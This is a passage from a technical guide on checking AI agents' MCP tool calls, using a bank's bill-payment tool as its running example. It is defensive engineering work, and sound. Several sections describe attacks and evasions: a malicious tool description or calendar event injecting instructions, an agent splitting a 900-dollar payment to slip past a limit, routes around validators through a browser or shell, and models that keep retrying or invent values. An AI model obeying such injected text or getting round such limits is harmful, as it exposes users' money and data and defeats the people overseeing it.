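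*Agent Seer* (2026), which scored models' calls to seven MCP servers, gives some evidence for keeping tools small. Scores were lower on servers whose tools had more arguments (a correlation of −0.60) and on those where a larger share of the arguments was optional (−0.66). Servers with more tools had somewhat better scores. Seven servers are too few to be conclusive, but both findings about arguments also held across 222 individual tools, with weaker correlations of about −0.3. Tools with many arguments may also score lower simply because they do harder things.

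The main drawback of offering many tools is that the model has to choose among them. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) found that models use schemas to pick a tool as well as to fill in its arguments. In one test, two email tools were identical except that one had an optional field for copying in another person. When the request didn't mention copying anyone, the models picked the tool listed first in 81 to 100 percent of trials. So if a bank offers two payment tools that differ only in their limits, the order in which they are listed may determine which limit applies.

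Afsar's running servers had a median of eight tools, though one had 300, and a host may connect to several servers at once. Someone also has to write and maintain each narrow tool, and users will want things that none of them covers. It makes sense to narrow the operations that change something first, because a wrong call does the most harm there. A broad search tool that can only read public data may need little narrowing.

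### Arguments that the server supplies

In the bank's example, removing the `from_account` argument did the most to narrow what an agent can request. The bank already knows whose credentials came with the request, so it can look up the account itself. An agent using `pay_bill` has no way to ask to pay the plumber from another customer's account, a request that the original tool allowed and the bank had to catch with a permission check.

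The same idea can cover most of a payment. If the bank stores incoming bills and gives each one an identifier, a tool could take only that identifier, and the server would read the payee and the amount from its own records. The model could still choose the wrong bill, but it could not misread a digit of the amount or send 120 instead of 12,000 cents. The server must still check that the bill belongs to this customer. Under Model Context Protocol guidance, an identifier issued by a server "is a name, not a capability", so holding it does not prove permission.

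This design is less flexible. If a customer with two accounts wants to choose between them, the bank can offer the labels "current" and "savings" and translate them into account numbers itself. The bank also has to know which customer it is serving, which it can't do if a company's agent uses one shared credential for everyone. The design also requires trusting whatever creates the records. If a fraudster can add a bill to the customer's list, the agent can pay it with a valid call.

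Removing an argument from the schema is not enough if the code still reads it. The Markdownify tool's published schema lists only the address, but the code that Shi and colleagues print also reads a `uvPath` field and uses the server's own settings only when that field is missing. The schema allows unknown fields, so a caller can set a value that the server should have chosen.

### Required fields and invented values

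A required field prevents the agent from omitting a value, but the agent may invent one instead. If the user says "pay the plumber" and the agent has no invoice, the call must still include an amount, and any whole number from 1 to 500 will pass validation.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) studied this effect in thirteen models, using questions that had no answer. In one set, a model saw a social-media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, and had to describe how people were reacting. Usman asked for the answer in prose, in a JSON form where every field allowed a value such as "insufficient evidence", and in a JSON form with required fields and no such value. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2 percent of the prose answers and in all 40 trials with the second JSON form.

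Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to invent reactions, which fits GPT-5.5 well but several other models less well. Eight of the nine open-weight models already invented reactions in more than 80 percent of their prose answers, so the form could raise that rate only a little. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented reactions in 55 percent of its prose answers but refused every time to fill in the required form.

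Allowing an "insufficient evidence" value stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing answers and mostly stopped Claude Opus 4.8, but the nine open-weight models still invented them in 60 to 100 percent of trials. In a second set of questions, about untranscribed support calls, GPT-5.5 always invented a value for the customer's mood, which it had to pick from a list. It never invented a quotation from the customer, because it could write "no quote available" in the string. A closed list excludes the invented identifiers that Chethan found, but it also prevents a model from answering "I don't know" unless the schema author includes that option.

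These models were filling in forms, whereas an agent can ask the user instead of calling a tool. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examined that choice in a widely used test of tool calling, where many requests come in two versions, one complete and one missing a needed value or function. Across 223 such pairs, seven models made no call that would change something on 52 to 78 percent of the incomplete requests. In those cases, they usually asked for what was missing or reported it.

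GPT-5.4 was the most careful of the seven models. In a larger sample of requests with a missing value, it attempted such a call 11.4 percent of the time, and 22.8 percent after a one-sentence instruction to act without asking questions. Some of these attempts were reasonable steps that did not need the missing value. Liu and Han did not compare required with optional fields, so their results don't show how much effect the word `required` has. Together, the two studies suggest that models often invent values when they have to return a completed form, and do so less often, but still frequently, when they can ask.

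Making the amount optional is not enough by itself, because the bank would then have to choose one. The bank could add "not stated" to the list of payees, which brings the number of valid calls to 3,000, and answer the extra 500 with a request for more information. MCP also lets a server respond to a call by requesting input, with a short form for the user. The host collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. This helps only when the model leaves the field empty, since a server cannot distinguish an invented 120 from a real one. For an amount that matters, the bank can remove the field from the model's control and always ask the user, although this interrupts the user for every payment.

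### What no argument schema can express

A schema can't express some rules even when the call contains all the information needed to check them. JSON Schema has no standard keyword for comparing two arguments, so an MCP server for Booth and Liu's hotel would still have to compare the two dates in its own code.

Other rules depend on facts outside the call, so a schema cannot express them. A validator checks only the arguments against the schema, so it returns the same result for identical calls. But a payment of 500 dollars to the landlord may be fine when the customer requests it and fraudulent when someone else does. It may be fine on the first of the month and a mistake an hour later, when the rent has already gone out. It may also fail because the account holds only 50 dollars.

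A server can include some of these facts in the schema by filling in the list of payees from its database each time a host requests the tools. The list is correct at that moment, but a host may store it, and the customer may delete a payee before the agent makes a call. The server therefore has to check the payee again when the call arrives.

Many agent mistakes involve facts of this kind. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 9,595 coding-agent calls that rested on false assumptions. In more than 85 percent of them, the agent was wrong about the files on the machine or about which names were available in the Python code. The argument schema accepts a path to a file that does not exist because the path is still a string.

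## Where to check a call and what to return when it fails

The bank's narrow `pay_bill` schema has no effect until a program compares calls with it. That program could run in the service that generates the model's text, in the host, in a gateway between the host and the bank, or on the bank's own server. It can use the same schema in all four places, but it has access to different information in each, and the bank has to trust different people to run the check.

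| Where the check runs | Whom the bank must trust | What the check can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| During generation | The host and the model's operator | The schema | Rules that the generator doesn't support; the bank's records; calls from other software |
| In the host | The host | The schema, the user's request and the rest of the conversation | The bank's records; calls from other hosts |
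| In a gateway | Whoever runs the gateway and the network | The call, the credentials and the traffic to every server behind the gateway | The user's request; the bank's records; calls that go around the gateway |
| At the provider | Nobody else | The call, the credentials and the bank's records | The user's request; payments that the agent makes by another route |

### During generation

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around the model picks one. In schema-constrained generation, that software turns the tool schema into a grammar, then excludes at each step any token that could not lead to text the grammar allows. After `"payee": "`, the model can only continue with the beginning of "plumber", "landlord" or one of the other three names.

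Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes this option for Claude models. A developer turns it on by adding `"strict": true` to a tool's definition. The model then always gives a count of two passengers as the number 2, where it might otherwise give the text "two" or "2". Anthropic tells developers that with the option on, they have "no need to validate and retry tool calls". That may be enough for a developer who wants to keep their own program from crashing, but the bank can't rely on it, because the call arrives as ordinary JSON and nothing in it proves that the option was on.

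The grammar also covers only part of JSON Schema, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists numeric limits, string lengths and recursive schemas among the features that its structured outputs do not support. A developer defining `pay_bill` on AWS would have to leave the 500-dollar maximum out of the schema and enforce it elsewhere. For a small range, the developer can list every allowed value instead, as Anthropic does for passenger numbers from 1 to 10 in a flight-booking example.

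Lists of allowed values can raise a privacy problem. Anthropic stores compiled schemas for up to 24 hours with less protection than it gives messages, so it forbids developers from putting protected health information in schemas, including in these lists. A payee list that names the customer's clinic might break that rule.

Constrained generation can also hide a mistake. Suppose the user asks to pay the gardener, who is not a saved payee. If the model writes "gardener", an ordinary validator rejects the call, and the model can explain the problem to the user. Under constrained generation, once the model has started a `pay_bill` call, it has to choose one of the five saved names, and every later validator accepts the call. The model may detect the problem before it starts the call, but the grammar doesn't help it do so.

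### In the host

The host has the user's request, so it is the only practical place to compare a call with what the user wanted. It can also show the call to the user before anything leaves the machine. PAIML's *Input Validation and Output Schemas*, a guide to an MCP toolkit for Rust, reports that many clients check arguments against the schema before sending them. It tells server authors to validate them too, because some clients don't.

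A host can also use validation to help the model choose a tool. In *Try, Check and Retry*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) split a long list of tools into groups and had the model attempt a call from each group. A validator dropped every call with an unknown tool, an unknown or missing argument, or a value of the wrong type. The model then wrote its final call after being shown only the tools from the remaining calls.

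With 20 candidate tools, this method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, from 29 to 55 percent. But a simple search that showed the model only the most relevant tools raised it to 45 percent on its own. The grouping, the validator and the second attempt together added about nine points, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

### In a gateway

A company can put one gateway in front of several servers to apply the same rules to all its agents. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires clients to copy the method and the tool's name from each call into HTTP headers, so a gateway can block a tool without reading the body of the request. Providers can also mark arguments for copying, but only strings, integers and true-or-false values that are not inside a list. A gateway that reads only headers could recognize a payment to the landlord,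 but it could not check a list of transfers. To compare a whole call with its schema, the gateway has to parse the body.

Copying values from a request's body into its headers recreates an old SOAP problem, where a gateway checks one part of a message while the service acts on another. MCP therefore requires any server that processes the body to reject a request whose headers don't match the body. Older versions of MCP lack this rule, so a gateway that relies on the headers should refuse requests that declare an older version.

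Some gateways translate tool calls into requests to an ordinary web interface, and a mistake in the translation can undo an earlier check. The Agentic AI Foundation describes research on four such gateways, all of which let tool arguments alter other parts of the outgoing request, such as its path or headers. For example, if a gateway builds the address `/payees/{name}/history` from a free string, a name containing a slash or a question mark can turn it into a different request. This can't happen if the name must come from a fixed list of five payees. One of the four gateways, agentgateway, now encodes such characters and accepts only headers that the interface's contract declares.

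A gateway is most useful for deciding which tools an agent can see. In GitHub's setup for automated coding work, described in *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026), the MCP server can only read, a separate job with its own permissions does the writing, and the gateway's list determines the agent's tools. In one GitHub workflow, an agent called a repository-search tool 342 times in a single run, or 58 percent of its tool calls, although the workflow only scanned local file changes and had no use for the tool. Leaving the tool off the list would have prevented these calls, whereas a schema would have allowed any search that was valid, as each of these may have been.

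### At the provider

Every `pay_bill` call has to reach the bank's server, whichever host or model sent it. A check there does not depend on anyone else's software, and it can use the bank's records. Kearns therefore advises providers to enforce limits somewhere they control instead of relying on the calling agent to stay within them. The customer still has to trust the bank to run the check.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) places its firmest requirements on servers. They must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs. If a tool has an output schema, the server's structured results must conform to it.

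The corresponding duties for clients are mostly recommendations. Clients should show the user the arguments before sending them, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, check results before the model reads them, set timeouts and keep a log. A host that does none of this can still conform to the protocol. The protections that could take the user's request into account are optional, so whether anything stops a valid but unwanted payment may depend on how carefully the host's developers built it.

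The bank should treat its own check as decisive. Earlier checks are still useful because they catch mistakes sooner, and a host may be able to correct a call without contacting the bank.

### Routes around the check

A check at the provider limits an agent only if the agent has no other way to produce the same effect. If the host gives the agent `pay_bill` and also a browser with an open session on the bank's website, the agent can make any payment the website allows without going through the `pay_bill` validator. Similarly, if the agent has a shell on a machine that holds a credential for the bank's payment system, it can send that system its own request, with any payee and any amount.

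Adding a schema to the browser tool would not help much. The schema could require a click to have two whole numbers as its position, but the same position may be blank on one page and a "Pay" button on the next. (Anthropic's ready-made toolsets for using a computer or a browser do not accept strict mode anyway.)

The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Security Best Practices* warns that clients can bypass an MCP server's rate limits and request validation if they can use a token directly with the service behind it. An MCP server must therefore refuse tokens that were not issued for it, and it must not pass a client's token on to that service.

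In the bank's case, the customer's host would hold a token that works only at the MCP server. The server would use a separate credential for the payment system, which the agent would never have access to. The same guidance recommends starting with a token for low-risk operations and asking for more permission when a task needs it.

An agent's other tools affect risk even when they come from different providers. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on tool annotations describes risk as a property of the whole session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers. The post cites a demonstration that used a malicious event description in Google Calendar, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine, and it calls the code tool the linchpin of the attack. Argument checks in the calendar server could not have limited what the code tool did.

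The agent's operator can close some routes by keeping credentials off the machine and running the shell without network access to the bank. If a route has to stay open, the operator should set the limit at a point that every route passes through. For example, a daily limit on the account applies to payments from the tool, the website and the shell, whereas a maximum in the `pay_bill` schema applies only to `pay_bill`.

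### Protecting the contract

A user's host may also connect to servers whose providers the user barely knows, and each provider writes its own contract. The model reads a tool's description as text, in the same context as the user's request. A dishonest weather provider could add a line to its tool's description telling the model to put the user's account number in the `location` argument. If the contract allows any string there, the call is valid, and a check at the provider doesn't protect the user because the provider is the attacker.

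Annotations are no more reliable. MCP has four hints about a tool's behaviour: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. If a provider omits a hint, the default is the worst case. But as Model Context Protocol points out, a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. In the project's first discussion of annotations, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a flag it can't trust.

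One reasonable approach is to use unverified hints only to add safeguards. For example, a host can show a warning because an unknown server marks a tool as destructive, but it should not skip a confirmation because that server marks a tool as read-only.

Most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust, according to the same post, but the tool definitions can change afterwards. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change and recommends, but does not require, that the server notify clients. *Why MCP security is different* notes that the operator of a remote server can change descriptions at will, or on a timer, without the user doing anything. A local server's definitions change only when the user installs an update, which gives the user a chance to review the changes, though few people do.

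The remedy is to pin a reviewed version of each tool's definition. Someone reads the complete definition, including the name, description, schemas and annotations, and the host or gateway stores a hash of it, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any character changes. Whenever the server sends its tool list, the software recomputes the hashes and withholds any tool that no longer matches until someone reviews the difference. It should put the fields in a fixed order before hashing, so that harmless reordering does not cause a mismatch.

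A hash covers only the text of the definition. A schema can use the keyword `$ref` to point to rules stored at a web address, and whoever controls that address can loosen the rules without changing the hash. A reviewed contract should therefore contain all its rules. Kearns explains that MCP software must not fetch such addresses automatically, and should also limit schema depth and validation time, because attackers can supply schemas.

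Pinning is harder when part of a definition is meant to change. If the bank fills in the list of payees from its database, every new payee changes the hash. The host could leave the list out of the hash, but then nobody would have reviewed the list's contents.

A dishonest server could also replace a contract mid-task by deliberately causing an error for mismatched headers and arguments. After such an error, MCP recommends that the client fetch the tool list again and retry with any new headers. To prevent the replacement, the host has to compare the new list with the pinned version before retrying.

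Pinning a contract also does not stop the provider from changing the code behind it. The weather service can start selling the locations it receives without changing its definition. An honest provider should load its validator's schema from its own reviewed files, never from anything the caller sends.

### Errors for software and errors for the model

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can report a failed call in two ways. It returns a protocol error for an unknown tool, a malformed request or a fault in the server. The client handles this error and may or may not show it to the model. The server returns a tool result marked as an error when validation fails, a service behind the tool fails or a business rule forbids the call. The protocol recommends that clients give these results to the model so it can correct the call.

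A `pay_bill` call for 900 dollars might receive this reply:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "amount_dollars is 900, but the maximum is 500. Nothing was paid."
      }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The protocol used to put "invalid arguments" in one error category and "invalid input data" in the other, so servers handled the same validation error differently. The current rule comes from *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal that the project accepted.

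The proposal's example is a flight-booking tool that requires a date in the future. When a user gave only a day and month, the coding program Cursor typically sent a date in 2024 and repeated the same request three times, because the model never received the reason for the rejection. An error that included today's date would let it correct the year. The proposal doesn't measure how often this works, but a model can hardly correct a mistake without information about what went wrong.

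The accounting program can respond to a SOAP fault only as its developer planned, for example by logging it, showing the bookkeeper a message or trying again later. It can't read the text of the fault and work out that a date is in the wrong year. Resending the same invalid message produces the same fault until a person changes the data or the code. An agent can use the error text to decide what to do next, so the wording matters much more.

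A clear error message can also help an agent get around a limit. "The maximum is 500" lets a model correct a typing error, but a model trying to pay 900 dollars can respond with two valid calls, one for 500 and one for 400. If the limit exists so that a person approves large payments, the message should tell the model to ask the customer, and the server still has to add up the payments. For tools from unknown providers, the error text is as suspect as the description, since either can contain instructions for the model.

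### A rejected transfer of 12,500 dollars

In *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, Caldeira (2026) used a fictitious bank to demonstrate the rejection and repair of tool calls for the Agentic AI Foundation. The bank's `transfer_funds` tool requires a compliance code for any amount above 10,000 dollars. Caldeira published the tool with two contracts. One states the rule only in the description, while the other enforces it with an `if` and `then` rule that requires the exact code `CMP-DEMO-2026`. The model, prompt and transfer ledger are the same in both cases.

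On each route, the agent first tries to transfer 12,500 dollars without the code. The gateway forwards the call without checking it against the schema; this demonstration leaves that check to the tool server.

With the description-only contract, the call passes and reaches the ledger, which rejects it. The agent receives only "transfer rejected". It can't tell whether a field is missing or the account is short of money, so it doesn't try to fix the call.

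With the strict contract, the server stops the call before it reaches the ledger and returns the message `'compliance_approval_code' is a required property`. The program running the agent's loop identifies this as a validation error and passes it to the model. The model copies the approval code from the user's prompt and calls the tool again. The new arguments fit the schema, and the ledger records the transfer.

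The strict contract gave the agent an error it could act on, but it did not make the bank any safer here, since the ledger refused the incomplete transfer on both routes. Even a useful error may not require a schema. The code on the description-only route could have named the missing field, but it was deliberately written to replace the reason for the refusal with a vague message.

Caldeira also staged the mistake by leaving the code out of the first call, because a capable model would often have included it. The demonstration therefore shows how repair works, but not how often agents need it or succeed at it.

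### Why a code in the schema is not an approval

Any caller that can read the strict contract can copy `CMP-DEMO-2026` from it. The validator checks that the code matches, but a match is no evidence that anyone in the compliance department looked at the transfer. Caldeira warns that the agent may fill in the field with a code from an authorised source but can't create a business approval by doing so. In a real bank, the server would have to verify the approval itself and keep the code out of the published schema.

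Keeping a fixed code secret would only help until an agent received it once, because the agent could then use it for every later transfer. An approval that the server issues for a particular request avoids this. The server can ask for it by responding to the call with a form for the user, as it would for a missing amount. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) also lets the server attach a block of data called `requestState`, which the host must return unchanged when it resends the call. The server checks the answers and the block before it makes the transfer.

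The block passes through the client, so the server must assume that an attacker may have changed it. If the block affects what the server permits, the server must protect it, for example by signing it with a secret key. The protocol also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the request, so that nobody can use the block for someone else's transfer or a different one. Someone could still use the same block twice before it expires, so for a payment the server must also record the blocks it has accepted.

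In *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, Caldeira (2026) built this sequence for an agent's request to run a destructive script on a production database. The server signed the script name, the database cluster name and the time, and rejected the block after five minutes or if any of these details did not match. The demonstration left out the user's identity, although Caldeira recommends including it.

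A valid block proves only that the server asked for approval, not that a person gave it. The host collects the answer, and a careless or compromised host could let the model fill in the form. For a transfer of 12,500 dollars, the bank would do better to ask the customer in its own app and check its own record of the answer when the call returns.

### Limiting retries

An agent that can correct a rejected call can also keep guessing. Caldeira recommends that the program running the agent's loop allow repairs only after validation errors, refuse to resend arguments that have already failed, and cap the number of attempts. How the host should respond depends on what came back:

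| Response to the call | What the host should do |
|---|---|
| A field is missing or wrong, and the user's request contains the right value | Let the model correct that field and retry |
| A field is missing, and nobody has supplied the value | Ask the user |
| The account has too little money, or a policy forbids the payment | Stop and tell the user |
| The credentials do not permit the operation | Remember the refusal, and retry only if the user grants more permission |
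| The server requests input | Collect it from the user, with a cap on the number of rounds |
| The tool is unknown | Fetch the tool list and compare it with the pinned version |
| No reply arrives | Find out whether the payment went through before sending another |

The host needs the cap as well as the rule against identical arguments, because a model that invents compliance codes sends different arguments each time and only the cap stops it. The host should also compare the repaired call with the original. If the error was a missing code but the new call also changes the recipient, the host should treat it as a new payment and ask the user to confirm again. Converting the string "120" to the number 120 is a repair. A change from 900 dollars to 500 also satisfies the schema, but it alters what the user asked for.

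The host has to enforce these rules in code, because a model may keep retrying after being told to stop. The bank cannot tell whether a given host enforces them, so it needs limits of its own. Besides the rate limit that MCP requires, it could suspend an agent's access to a tool after several rejected calls in a row.

Caldeira does not suggest a particular number of retries. For payments the limit should probably be very low, perhaps one or two. If a model still can't produce a valid call after a clear error message, it probably lacks information that only the user or the bank can supply.

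## Adding rules on permission, state and effects

A `pay_bill` call that passes the schema check can still break rules that depend on the caller or the state of the account, so the bank needs further checks. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, tested an unprotected agent built on a 26-billion-parameter model. Of the agent's calls that changed something, 36.8 percent broke the written policy, even on a lenient reading of one clause.

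### Six steps at the provider

A provider can handle each call in this order:

1. Identify the caller from the credentials that came with the request.
2. Validate the arguments against the tool schema.
3. Authorise the call, by checking that this caller may perform this operation on this particular account, payee or bill.
4. Test the preconditions, which are conditions that must hold before the call may run, such as a sufficient balance.
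5. Execute the call.
6. Verify that the result is what the operation should have produced.

The identity has to come from the credentials because the model writes the arguments and could put any name in them. Validation comes before authorisation because a rule about an amount only makes sense if the amount is a number. Authorisation comes before the preconditions because error messages can leak information. If the bank checked the balance first, someone with no right to an account could work out its balance by trying different amounts and seeing which ones get an "insufficient funds" reply.

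### Rules on argument values

Suppose a customer shares the household account with an adult son, who may pay bills of up to 200 dollars. Both use the same `pay_bill` tool, with its maximum of 500. The bank can add the lower limit as a rule in Cedar, a policy language from AWS (simplified here):

```
permit (
  principal == Customer::"son",
  action == Action::"pay_bill",
  resource == Account::"household"
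) when { context.input.amount_dollars <= 200 };
```

Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits, so the son's agent can't pay 300 dollars unless another rule allows it. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends running such rules at a gateway, where the operator can audit and change them without redeploying the tool. It recommends a separate reasoning check for constraints between arguments, such as a start date that must come before an end date.

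A gateway can apply the son's limit, but a rule about the account's balance needs the bank's records.

These rules have to run outside the model. If the host only told the model never to pay more than 200 dollars for the son, the model would usually comply, but a misreading or an injected instruction could lead it to pay more. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should treat the model's output as an input to the authorisation decision and never as the decision itself. *NOMOS* extends this to the facts on which a decision depends. Its gate uses only real tool results and what the user wrote, so a claim by the model, such as that the customer has approved a payment, does not change the gate's decision.

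### Checking ownership on every call

Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, an identifier such as a bill number is a handle, which only names the bill, so the server should check the caller's right to the bill on every call. The handle is not a capability, which in computer security means a token that grants access to whoever holds it. A bill number alone should not grant access, because an agent can easily end up with the wrong one. The model may miscopy a digit, or a malicious email may supply the number of someone else's bill.

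The server should therefore look for bill 7731 only among this customer's bills, and return the same "no such bill" error whether the bill belongs to someone else or does not exist. It should check ownership on every call, not only when it issues the handle, because the customer may withdraw the son's access at noon while the son's agent still holds handles from the morning.

A server without a login cannot check who is calling, so it has to give access to anyone who holds the handle. The same guidance says the handle should then be long and random enough to resist guessing, and should expire. That may be acceptable for a shopping basket, but not for a bank account. The guidance is not binding, and the protocol treats a handle as an ordinary string, so schema validation will not reveal that a server skips the ownership check.

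### What the survey of authorisation architectures recommends

Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements from their literature review and rate how well several designs meet them. One of these designs is an MCP server that uses OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant an application limited access to an account.

| Requirement | What it could mean for the bank | Rating of MCP with OAuth |
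|---|---|---|
| Every call traces back to a person | The log records which customer the agent acted for | Partial |
| Delegation is explicit | The customer grants "household bills up to 500 dollars" instead of "payments" | Substantial |
| Authority narrows when one agent passes work to another | A helper agent that reads invoices can't pay them | None |
| Limits cover the combined use of information | The agent can't piece together more from several tools than its task requires | None |
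| Permission ends with the task | Cancelling a task also stops its pending calls | Substantial |
| An independent program checks each call | The bank's server decides, and the model does not | Substantial |
| Records resist tampering | The customer can dispute a payment using the log | Partial |

Two of the authors assigned the ratings from published documentation, so the ratings are judgements, not test results. The "substantial" rating for an independent check means only that the server checks the token and its scope on every request. The authors add that this design has no policy on arguments or on the sequence of calls, so the bank would still have to write the son's 200-dollar rule.

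The survey also recommends matching the checks to the risk. Low-risk reads need only a narrow token and a log. Riskier operations need a check at the server. Payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders need fresh approval from the owner. A host that applies these tiers to other people's tools has to classify them itself, because it can't trust the tools' annotations.

Asking the customer to approve every household bill would remove much of the benefit of having an agent. A bank could reasonably allow small payments to saved payees without approval if it limits their total.

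The checklist at the end of the survey includes two questions: whether any authorisation depends on the model being truthful about its intent, and whether any two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires. The authors believe these questions don't yet have satisfactory answers for most deployments. They found no mechanism that limits the combined use of information according to the task, and they consider this the least satisfied of their requirements. Limiting a sum of money is much easier, because the server can add up the amounts.

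### A limit of 1,000 dollars a day

Suppose the bank allows no more than 1,000 dollars a day to leave the household account through agents. An agent then calls `pay_bill` three times to send the landlord 400 dollars:

| Payment | Already paid today | Total with this payment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $0 | $400 | Accept |
| $400 | $400 | $800 | Accept |
| $400 | $800 | $1,200 | Refuse |

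The three calls have identical arguments, so a schema validator has to accept all of them or none. A maximum below 400 would block the first payment, and a maximum of 400 or more would allow the third. Publishing a new maximum of 200 after the second payment may not work, because a host may still be using a stored copy of the old schema. MCP also seems to rule this out, because it forbids a server's set of tools from varying as a side effect of other requests on the same connection.

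The bank's server can enforce the limit by keeping a running total:

```python
with database.transaction():
    account = lock(customer.account)
    if account.paid_today + amount > 1000:
        refuse("This would exceed today's limit. Ask the customer.")
    if account.balance < amount:
        refuse("The account does not hold enough money.")
    pay(account, payee, amount)
    account.paid_today += amount
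```

The lock prevents what *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls stale authorisation, in which another operation changes the relevant state between the decision and its effect. If the agent has paid 400 dollars and then sends the other two calls at the same moment, a server without the lock could read a total of 400 for each call, calculate a new total of 800 for each, and pay both. The account would then be 200 dollars over its limit, even though each check applied the rule correctly.

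This limit can be exact because the amount is specified in the call before it runs. *Agent Contracts* (2026) applies budgets to agents' use of computing resources, which often can't be measured until a call ends. Such a budget can block later calls, but it can't prevent a single call from exceeding it. A tool that buys shares at the market price has a similar problem unless the call includes a maximum price.

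The bank also has to decide what counts as a day. With a calendar day, an agent can spend 1,000 dollars just before midnight and another 1,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this but is harder to explain to customers. The total should cover the whole account, since separate totals would let each new agent spend another 1,000 dollars. If a payment times out, it should count towards the total until the bank knows it failed.

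If these details are right, the rule limits the loss from an agent's payments to 1,000 dollars in any 24 hours. Losses can still add up over longer periods, so an attacker who controls the agent unnoticed for a week could take 7,000 dollars.

### Other rules that depend on earlier calls

A running total is only one kind of rule with memory. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts policies by what a program has to know to check them:

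| What the check needs | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| The current call alone | No payment above 500 dollars |
| Information from earlier in the task | The payee must appear in a bill that the agent has retrieved |
| Earlier events and their times | The customer must have confirmed the payee within the past hour |
| The meaning of free text | The payment note must describe the bill accurately |

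The fourth kind is beyond the structural checks that the paper studies.

*Sapien* (2026) gives an example of the second kind. A user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". Nobody can specify the correct recipient or amount until the agent reads the list of transactions. A rule that allows only the two necessary tools, `list_transactions` and `send_money`, still lets the agent send any amount to anyone. A rule with memory can use the transactions the agent has read to restrict the refund to the sender and amount of a payment from the previous week. If two people sent money that week, such a rule would still allow the agent to refund the wrong one.

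### Preconditions and postconditions

The computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed in 1969 to describe a piece of a program by what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. The usual notation is

{P} t {Q}

where t is the operation, P its precondition and Q its postcondition. If P holds and t finishes, then Q holds. For a payment of *a* dollars, the bank's contract might be:

- P: the customer has saved this payee, the balance is at least *a*, and today's total plus *a* is at most 1,000.
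- Q: the balance is lower by *a*, today's total is higher by *a*, and the ledger contains exactly one new payment.

In Hoare's logic, a person or a program proves from the code that Q will follow from P. Agent systems usually test both conditions at run time, so the two give very different protection. If the precondition fails, the server refuses the call and nothing happens, but if the postcondition fails, the tool has already run. If all the changes are in the bank's own database, the server can test Q before it commits the transaction and undo everything if the test fails. It can't do that once the money has gone to another bank or an email has been sent.

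### ToolGate's order of checks

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give every tool a contract of this form and keep a store of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type. Their published algorithm works like this:

1. It fills the store from the user's request, for example with the location "New York" and the date "today".
2. The model either answers the user or describes the kind of tool it needs.
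3. A search finds suitable tools and ranks them.
4. The software tests the first tool's precondition against the store, and skips the tool if the test fails.
5. It generates the tool's arguments.
6. It runs the tool.
7. It tests the postcondition against the result. If the result passes, the software adds it to the store. Otherwise it discards the result, marks the tool as failed and tries the next one.

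The precondition test in step 4 runs before the arguments exist. It can confirm that the store contains a location, but it can't compare an amount with a balance, because there is no amount yet. The bank therefore needs another test after step 5 to enforce its daily limit.

The postcondition test is also risky for tools that change something. In the paper's example, a weather service returns the temperature and conditions but omits the humidity, which the postcondition requires. ToolGate discards the answer and calls a second weather service. Calling another service is harmless for a weather report, but it may not be for a payment. If a payment tool paid the landlord 400 dollars but didn't return a receipt number that the postcondition required, ToolGate would not record the payment in its store. It would then try the next payment tool, which could pay the landlord another 400 dollars.

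Liu and colleagues compared ToolGate with five other methods, using four models and two collections of tasks. One of these, MCP-Universe, uses real MCP servers, and they ran three of its six domains: navigation, code repositories and finance. They also removed parts of ToolGate to measure what each contributed. With GPT-5.2, the average success rates on MCP-Universe were:

| Method | Tasks completed |
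|---|---|
| ToolGate | 57.0% |
| ToolGate without preconditions | 52.5% |
| ToolGate without postconditions | 46.2% |
| ToolGate without either | 37.6% |
| ToolChain*, the best of the other methods | 51.5% |

The lead over ToolChain* is only two of the 33 repository tasks and two of the 40 finance tasks. Removing both conditions causes a much larger drop, which is better evidence that the contracts help.

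The checks rejected 29.4 percent of attempted calls on MCP-Universe, 17.6 percent at the precondition and 11.8 percent at the postcondition. More than half of the postcondition failures were empty results, which an agent might otherwise have taken for progress. The largest group of precondition failures, 8.4 percent of calls, contained made-up values such as false file identifiers, and another 5.1 percent of calls had format errors. The precondition test in the published algorithm runs before the arguments exist, so it could not have caught these errors. Either the software differs from the algorithm or the count includes some other check.

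The experiments measured task completion and did not include attacks or harmful calls. Postconditions contributed more to success than preconditions did, but they are not better protection, because they are checked after the call runs, too late to prevent an irreversible action.

### Having a model write the contracts

*Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses a language model to propose these conditions. The model receives a tool's name, description, schema and documentation, and sometimes execution traces, which record the state before and after real or simulated calls. It returns lists of what the tool requires and what it produces, a risk label and optionally a cost. A program then translates the model's wording into a fixed vocabulary, so that "event identifier" always becomes the same variable, and rejects malformed answers.

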